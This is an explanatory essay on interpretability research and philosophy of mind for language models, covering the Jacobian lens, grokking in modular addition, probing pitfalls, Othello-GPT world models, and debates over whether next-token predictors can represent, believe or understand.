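In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way of reading activations, tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words from the model's own vocabulary. The lens measures how much a small change in the activations at a given layer alters the final-layer vector, at that position and at all later ones. It averages these effects over a thousand texts and passes the result through the model's usual conversion into token scores. For a given activation vector, this produces a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text. The older logit lens applies the final conversion directly to the middle layers. It often gives gibberish in the early ones because the network does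 not use the same coordinates at every layer.

In one example, the model was told to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens returned words for a bug in code the model was reading and for the biological function of a protein given only as a raw sequence.

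The researchers then suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read. The model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This ablation indicates that the model depends on the activations the lens translates, which a probe alone does not show. The researchers compare the arrangement to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

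### A complete case: adding on a circle

For a small enough network, researchers can give the procedure, the mapping and the evidence for both in full. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with a single block to add modulo 113. Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1, so the count starts again at 0 after passing p − 1. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2. The procedure they found in the network has three steps:

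1. The embedding turns each of the inputs a and b into points on several circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, and b in the same way.
2. The attention and feedforward steps add the two angles. They use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine.
3. The output weights turn the combined angle back by the angle of each possible answer c, and add the results for all the frequencies.

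Apart from a coefficient for each frequency, the score of an answer is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)  (summing over the chosen frequencies k)

A cosine is at its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens for every k at once when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

When p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, each step on the clock is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9, which is the position of 2. The network has to compute this from cosines and sines. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The scores for all seven answers are as follows.

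| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The three frequencies together raise this gap to 3.50, because each gives higher scores to different wrong answers and these differences cancel out in the sum. With p = 113, a single frequency would be almost useless, since some wrong answer would always score within 0.002 of the right one. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

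Nanda and colleagues first suspected this procedure because the activations rose and fell regularly as a or b increased. They then found that they could reconstruct the weights from the feedforward step to the scores almost exactly using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine and sine of the combined angle account for more than 90% of the variation in the activations along those directions. Accuracy fell to chance when they ablated the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they ablated all the others.

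They also replaced the network's scores with the formula, fitting one coefficient per frequency. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Since the formula does better than the network, what it leaves out is probably mostly noise. It also compresses more than 200,000 weights into one line of trigonometry and five frequencies.

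### From memorising to generalising

The network did not learn this procedure immediately. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of the training sums right and almost none of the others, as one would expect from a lookup table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

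Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and leaving a training run going.

Knowing the procedure let Nanda and colleagues track how it developed. Throughout training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with those five taken out. Both measures changed steadily long before accuracy on unseen sums improved. From this they divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training sums. Then the circular procedure gradually forms alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every update, removes the memorised part. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only in this last phase, and the jump did not happen without weight decay or something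 like it.

For a while, the network contained both a lookup table and a general method, and nobody could tell from its answers to the training sums which one had produced them. The general method developed steadily, which shows that an ability can appear suddenly in a model's behaviour without any sudden change inside the model.

Large language models also learn to add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But nobody has explained a whole large model this completely, and researchers disagree about whether to try.

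### One algorithm or several?

Other networks trained on the same task seemed to work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier findings. Zhong and colleagues discovered that some transformers average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called these circuits pizzas and the angle-adding ones clocks, and found both kinds within a single network. Plain feedforward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, whereas Nanda's transformer used five. Small changes to training settings could apparently lead to quite different algorithms.

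McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem is a shortcut for calculating with large clocks. Since 91 is 7 × 13, someone who wants an answer modulo 91 can work modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and then combine the results. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the possible answers are 3, 10, 17 and so on from the first, and 10, 23, 36 and so on from the second. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

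A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the lists can only be approximate. In the table for 5 + 4, the scores for k = 1 are positive for the answers 1, 2 and 3. For k = 2 they are positive for 2, 5 and 6, and for k = 3 they are positive for 0, 2 and 4. Each frequency gives a shortlist, and only 2 is on all three. On this account, the clock and pizza algorithms calculate their shortlists differently but combine them in the same way.

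The theory predicts that if the neurons respond in regular waves, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clock and pizza networks and in networks with a learned embedding, for both prime and composite moduli. They also found that neurons fit the wave pattern well in networks of one to four layers.

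The evidence for modular addition is broad, but some caution is in order. An earlier attempt to unify these results with those on another task, combining permutations of a list, failed when closer study of the permutation networks found a different mechanism. Marr's algorithmic level includes several levels of detail, and whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on which level the description uses. Clocks and pizzas use different algorithms if adding angles counts as a step, but the same algorithm if the only steps are drawing up shortlists and combining them.

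### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Clocks and pizzas are different networks. It would be more awkward if a single network had several incompatible explanations that each passed every test. Méloux and colleagues looked for this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

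Researchers first looked for where a network computes XOR by testing every part of it as if it were a complete network. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 interpretations of the logical steps its neurons could be carrying out. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

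Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out its value. Méloux and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable by the usual tests. When they widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Many explanations were equally simple, so choosing the simplest did not leave just one.

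All these networks are tiny, and real language models might not have the problem. The paper argues that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with size. It also reports 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that predicts well. Physicists have a similar choice in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but give the same predictions. But the claim that a model adds by rotation, or that it looks up a fact before using it, is about what happens inside the model, so it needs evidence against the alternatives. The account of Nanda's network is better supported than most because it draws on the weights, the activations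 and several kinds of ablation. A claim is much weaker if its only evidence is one circuit that produces the right outputs.

### Dead salmon

Standard methods can also find structure in a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper collects similar results from interpretability. Probes recover grammatical information from networks with random weights, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in them. Even causal methods can give plausible explanations of such networks.

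The researchers ran three probing tests of their own. In the first, they trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did far better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. In the second test, they trained probes to identify parts of speech, and only the middle layers of the real model did better than the random copies.

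A random network can do this well because its input already contains most of the answer. The word "dreadful" has its own embedding, and random layers scramble that embedding without destroying it, so the probe can still learn which words occur in bad reviews. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but high accuracy alone gives no reason to attribute it to BERT's training.

The third test, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, gave a more positive result. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks above. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing the embeddings through random blocks reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better. So the blocks learn to add some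 geographic information to the considerable amount already in the embeddings.

These comparisons lead to the simplest remedy. A researcher applies the method to a number B of randomised networks as well as to the real one, counts how many of them, m, score at least as well, and calculates

p = (1 + m)/(B + 1)

If p is small, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the method. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05. They don't need to be trained, and some comparisons only require shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random, so the test takes little compute even for large models. The choice of comparison matters, as the Pythia example shows, because randomising everything tests something different from randomising only the blocks.

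Random networks do not help when too many explanations fit. Méloux and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either A or B alone does not change the output. Real networks also survive such removals, which researchers call the hydra effect. "The network works through A" and "the network works through B" therefore both pass the usual test, and they are equally simple. But setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way, leaving only the one that includes both paths.

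In that example, the researcher knows in advance which change will separate the explanations. Finding the right change is an unsolved problem in a large network, where a backup path may be used only in certain contexts. Until someone finds it, Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one. Before the extra test on the two-path network, the researcher would report that either path is sufficient and that the evidence does not yet favour one over the other.

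## When an internal state represents something

Even when researchers know which activations cause a network's output, they can disagree about whether those activations represent anything. Engineers seldom worry about this, because they call almost any pattern of activations a representation if it correlates with the input or passes information from one layer to the next. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this usage makes the word nearly meaningless. Every activation lies between the input and the output, so even a network with random weights would be full of representations, and saying that a model represents grammar would be true but trivial.

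Cognitive scientists use "representation" more narrowly, for internal stand-ins that explain flexible behaviour. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An account of its nerves and muscles would vary with the conditions. But if the squirrel has internal states that stand for the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers every case.

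### Three conditions

In this narrower sense, a state represents X if it carries information about X, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong about X.

Yetman explains the first two conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink that the printer had in stock. Its owner uses the information about the streets to navigate but doesn't use the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Soaking up spilled milk with the map wouldn't be the right kind of use, because it doesn't use the information the map carries.

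Information has an exact measure. The mutual information between a state R and a property X is

I(R, X) = H(X) − H(X | R)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose that half the sentences in a test have plural subjects, so H(X) is 1 bit, and that a probe identifies singular and plural subjects correctly 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.71 bits about the subject's number. This condition is easy to meet, because almost everything correlates slightly with almost everything else.

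The possibility of error is harder to explain. Millière and Buckner use the standard example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that a history of selection determines this function. Evolution selected the frog's neural state, and training selects a network's internal states by favouring those that help reduce the loss.

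Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation, none of which concerns error. Yetman also denies that a representation has to lead to success, since a person who always lines up the map with the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. The third condition is compatible with this because it requires a standard that the state can fail to meet, but no particular rate of success.

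### Testing for a plural subject

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to show how researchers can test each condition. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is plural but the noun closest to the verb is singular, so a model that follows the nearest noun will produce "is".

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict from the activations at some layer whether the subject is singular or plural, then tests it on new sentences. Some sentences need a second noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet". Otherwise the probe might learn to detect the number of the nearest noun, and its accuracy would be weak evidence that the activations contain the subject's number.

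To test whether the model uses information about grammatical number, the researcher erases that information from the activations and leaves the rest as intact as possible. If the model relied on it, its verbs should stop agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which this happened.

The test for error starts with a mistake, such as the model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". The model may have registered the subject as singular, or correctly registered it as plural and gone wrong at a later step. If the probe reads "plural", the error probably arose later. If the probe reads "singular", the researcher shifts the activations towards "plural", changes nothing else, and runs the model again. A change from "is" to "are" would be evidence that the state misrepresented the subject as singular and that this caused the wrong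 verb. Millière and Buckner describe this last step as a test that researchers could run, not as one with a known result.

Even when a correction succeeds, calling the original state an error depends on a theory of what the state is for. Training favoured the state because it helped predict verbs, and English verbs normally agree with their subjects, which is a reason to read the state as standing for "singular subject". A sceptic could instead say that it stands for "singular subject or singular noun nearby", which would make it accurate for "cabinet".

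Number is a property of the text, so this example doesn't show whether training on text can also produce states that represent things outside the text. The best-known experiment to test this used a world small enough for researchers to know its exact state at every moment.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so you can't tell a disc's current colour just from who placed it.

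In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network received no rules or picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games.

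On new games, the version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with the move C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

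They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, not much better than their 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

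To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because the network partly restored the original board from earlier moves. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move and each missing legal one as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for boards that can occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that can't.

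Beckmann and Queloz retell Li's analogy for this result. A crow outside a window hears two friends calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the pieces on the board. When that person rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptical reply. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, but a powerful enough classifier could detect them in its numbers. That would not show that the climate model understands jet streams. Likewise, the probe with a hidden layer may have computed the board state itself from tangled activations.

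Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, weakened this objection by training linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for linear probes trained on black and white labels. The difference makes sense if the network encodes the board relative to the player. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. This is an exclusive-or pattern, which no linear probe can compute.

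The new labels also made editing much simpler. Adding a single vector for "mine" to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a square, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc, with 0.02 errors.

So Othello-GPT's board state meets the conditions of information and use. The edits also bear on error, because they make the state misdescribe the actual board, and the network then predicts moves that fit the wrong board. As with grammatical number, calling the state wrong assumes that its function is to track the actual board. Training gives some reason to think it is, since tracking the board helps the network predict legal moves.

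### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves correctly in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

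A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". As Millière and Buckner summarise it, the network works out the board using a large collection of independent local rules rather than a single compact procedure. Some of the rules conflict, but their combined output is usually right. An invented example of such a rule is that if I have just played B2, C2 was yours and D2 is mine, then C2 is now mine. A network of this kind would need separate rules for many particular squares, whereas someone who knows the game applies one principle to every line on the board.

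This finding is about how the network computes the board, while the probes and edits are about what it computes and whether it uses the result. Both can be right, because a patchwork of shortcuts can still produce the correct board. But a patchwork is more likely to fail in unusual cases, and whether this one counts as a model of the game depends on what "world model" means.

### Three standards for a world model

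Millière and Buckner start with a minimal definition of a world model as a representation whose structure matches that of some domain and on which the system's success depends. They consider Othello-GPT a clear case. Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together in the network's activation space and roughly reproduce the board's grid. They caution that a weaker version of this pattern appears even in an untrained network, and that nobody has shown exactly how the network uses the pattern.

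A stricter definition also requires coherence across the whole domain. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves structure (a homomorphism). For Othello, updating the internal board after a move should give the state that corresponds to the new position. Two games that reach the same position should therefore lead to equivalent states.

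The strictest definition requires the system to be able to use the model to plan, for instance by simulating several moves ahead and comparing the results. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. Its training only required it to predict the next move.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops tests of coherence, after first showing why checking for legal moves is not enough. In its example game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

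Their tests therefore use longer continuations, in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model distinguishes the continuations that are possible after only one of them. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which guarantees that any two distinct states in the simplest description of such a world differ in at least one possible continuation.

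One of the worlds was Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes, written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". Some learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. They also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. For the last column of the table, they replaced 10% of the model's choices with the legal option it ranked lowest and checked whether the model still completed a valid route or game.

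| Model | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |

Almost every next turn the Manhattan models predicted was legal, and linear probes could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. Random mistakes don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one.

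A compression score of 0.10 doesn't mean that the model was wrong about 90% of continuations, because the researchers sampled up to 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and counted a single disagreement as a failure. The championship model may also have a good reason to treat two histories of the same position differently, since earlier moves can reveal how good the players are. The failures after detours are harder to reconcile with an accurate map, because a driver who has one can recover from a wrong turn.

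By these tests, the Othello-GPT trained on random games, in which Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the board, meets the stricter definition almost perfectly. Only the championship version lacks a coherent model, although Millière and Buckner cite Vafa and colleagues, together with the bag of heuristics, as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks one. A collection of local rules can evidently produce coherent behaviour if training covers enough of the game. The Manhattan models satisfy the information condition but fail the coherence test, and the probes did not test whether the models use the information about their position.

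The same tests gave poor results for general language models available in 2024. GPT-4 solved every one of a set of puzzles about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 for compression because it often judged the same further clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. Later work has improved on some of the map results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returned to the Manhattan task and found that adding layers helped substantially, while widening them made almost no difference. But depth alone is not enough, since the random-walk model of Vafa and colleagues already had 48 layers.

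### From orbits to forces

A model could be coherent on the task it was trained for and still be unable to apply what it learned to a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with an "inductive bias probe". They trained a model a little further on a small set of examples from a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that has learned the structure of a domain should extrapolate in ways consistent with that structure.

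Their main example follows the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions made no physical sense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. For one sample it was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's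 law every time.

The test was arguably unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have learned that mass from the orbits. The researchers partly addressed this by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and giving it two examples of the right answer for every system in the test. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

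Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one not previously trained on Othello scored 0.71. When they trained models to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that the models recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

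This result need not contradict the near-perfect accuracy of the linear probes, because the two methods test different things. A linear probe searches all the activations for the board and may find information that the network uses only for predicting moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new. Othello-GPT can therefore have a world model in the minimal sense without readily applying it to other tasks. Similarly, the orbit model predicts orbits very accurately, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it has learned Newton's law.

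### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz draw a distinction close to the one between predicting orbits and knowing the law behind them. They start from a common view in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a network connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to the bridge's name in many languages and to photographs of it.

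State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts in ways that match facts. In a simplified network, one unit in a feedforward step becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight linking it to the direction for "in San Francisco" stores the fact that the bridge is there. The network can also represent that the bridge is not in Los Angeles, by lowering the activation for "Los Angeles" when the text mentions the bridge. Such facts stay fixed after training, whereas Othello-GPT has to update its facts about the board with every move. Beckmann and Queloz count Othello-GPT as evidence of understanding at this tier. They also compare it to the fruit fly in biology, because Othello is a closed world with perfect information, and success there doesn't guarantee success in the open-ended world that people write about.

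A model has principled understanding when it replaces a list of facts with a compact circuit that generates them, as the network did when it went from memorising sums to adding on a circle. The orbit model gets the facts right without having learned the principle behind them.

A network that reaches a higher tier keeps running simpler mechanisms in parallel, which Beckmann and Queloz consider an important difference from human thought. Othello-GPT, for example, has both the board circuit and the apparent late-game shortcuts. This makes it harder to know when to trust a model, because it may answer one question by a general method and a similar one by a shortcut, and both answers can look equally competent.

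### From representation to belief

Suppose a language model has a state that represents Madrid as the capital of Spain. Does it believe that Madrid is the capital? Belief seems to require more. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria in 2024, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- Accuracy: the state should track the truth.
- Coherence: it should be logically consistent. If it marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, it should mark "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false.
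- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work in different domains, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

In another study from the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. After training on a set of statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they must have been responding to something that goes with truth in ordinary sentences but not in negated ones. For example, a probe that detects whether "Madrid" and "Spain" belong together will accept both "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The researchers suggest that the probes may have detected whether a sentence resembles a simple positive statement from Wikipedia.

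The result counts against those probes more than against the models. A model might represent truth in a way the probes missed, and tests from 2024 are weak evidence about the models of 2026. But the result shows that a probe's high accuracy on a list of facts is not enough to identify a belief.

Editing experiments provide better evidence that facts inside a model have consequences. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses one in which Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When asked about walking to the tower, the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate, so the edit had affected more than one stored sentence. Budding argues that such models have tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. A model has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule explicitly but has an internal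 structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes. This requires more than behaving as if it followed the rule, but less than belief, since the model might still contradict itself elsewhere.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they think belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Someone who believes the shop is shut will not go there for milk, however you word the suggestion. A language model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt, so it is unclear whether stable beliefs and goals explain them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots plainly answer questions and that answering a question involves having beliefs, so nobody needs to look inside the network first to decide whether chatbots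 have them.

Beliefs also come in degrees, which are hard to measure in a language model. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that the three usual methods are all unreliable. A model's stated confidence is itself sampled text. How often it repeats an answer depends on settings such as temperature, which the user can change. The probabilities it assigns to tokens measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. If a model asked for the capital of Spain gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.6 and "The" a probability of 0.3, the split may reflect only different ways to begin the same answer.

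## Does being a next-word predictor rule out understanding?

Some people think that no discovery about a language model's internal states could show that it understands anything, because we already know how developers train it and how it computes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers train the model to predict tokens, and it computes each prediction by multiplying matrices.
2. These facts fully explain its output without mentioning understanding.
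3. If we can fully explain something without mentioning understanding, it gives us no reason to posit understanding.

The conclusion is that a model's output, however impressive, gives us no reason to think that the model understands anything.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. We normally infer minds from behaviour. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad remarked that after a lifetime of letters from a pen-pal, nobody would need to see the pen-pal to infer a mind. The argument rules out this inference for language models, but it doesn't show that they lack understanding.

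*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines a family of such arguments. In the paper's terms, a deflationist thinks that ascribing mental states to language models is always a mistake, while an inflationist thinks that at least some ascriptions are right. A deflationist can start from a model's training or from its mechanism. From either starting point, they may conclude that mental states are superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour, or that they are excluded, because the model lacks something they require. The examples in the table follow the paper's.

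| Starting point | Mental states are superfluous | Mental states are excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models report experiences because their training text is full of such reports, so the reports are no evidence of experience. | Models learn from text, and only a history of real conversation can produce an understanding of language. |
| Mechanism | Next-token prediction explains why models seem to assert things, so we need not credit them with beliefs. | Matrix multiplication involves no body, and only something with a body can feel pain. |

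The three-premise argument draws on both training and mechanism, and its conclusion is only that understanding is superfluous. Ruling out understanding would require an exclusion argument.

### "Just" a predictor

Developers train models to predict tokens, but an assistant also goes through post-training, including reinforcement learning. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues analyse mathematically how reinforcement learning improves on next-token prediction when the task is to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones.

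Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They argue that if we insist on the most basic description, we should say that a language model only crunches numbers. Few people describe it that way, because developers adjust the numbers to improve the predictions, which makes the system a predictor. By the same reasoning, further training for another purpose can make it more than a predictor.

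Their example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40, by contrast, was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has apparently never reformulated the basic product for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. An assistant resembles Play-Doh because developers have optimised it to answer questions.

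This argument corrects the description of the training, but it establishes at most what an assistant is for. A vending machine is for selling drinks, yet it understands nothing about selling. A deflationist can accept the correction and still say that a question-answering machine, like a predictor, needs no understanding. If training determines what a model is for, a base model, which has had no post-training, might also still be just a predictor.

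### What the training objective leaves open

A complete list of the arithmetic behind an answer explains that answer in one sense. "It was trained to predict the next token" is a weaker explanation because it would explain any other answer equally well.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that next-token prediction on varied text is a general description of many different tasks. For example, completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. A model may learn a shortcut from such examples instead of logic, but the objective gives no reason to think that it must.

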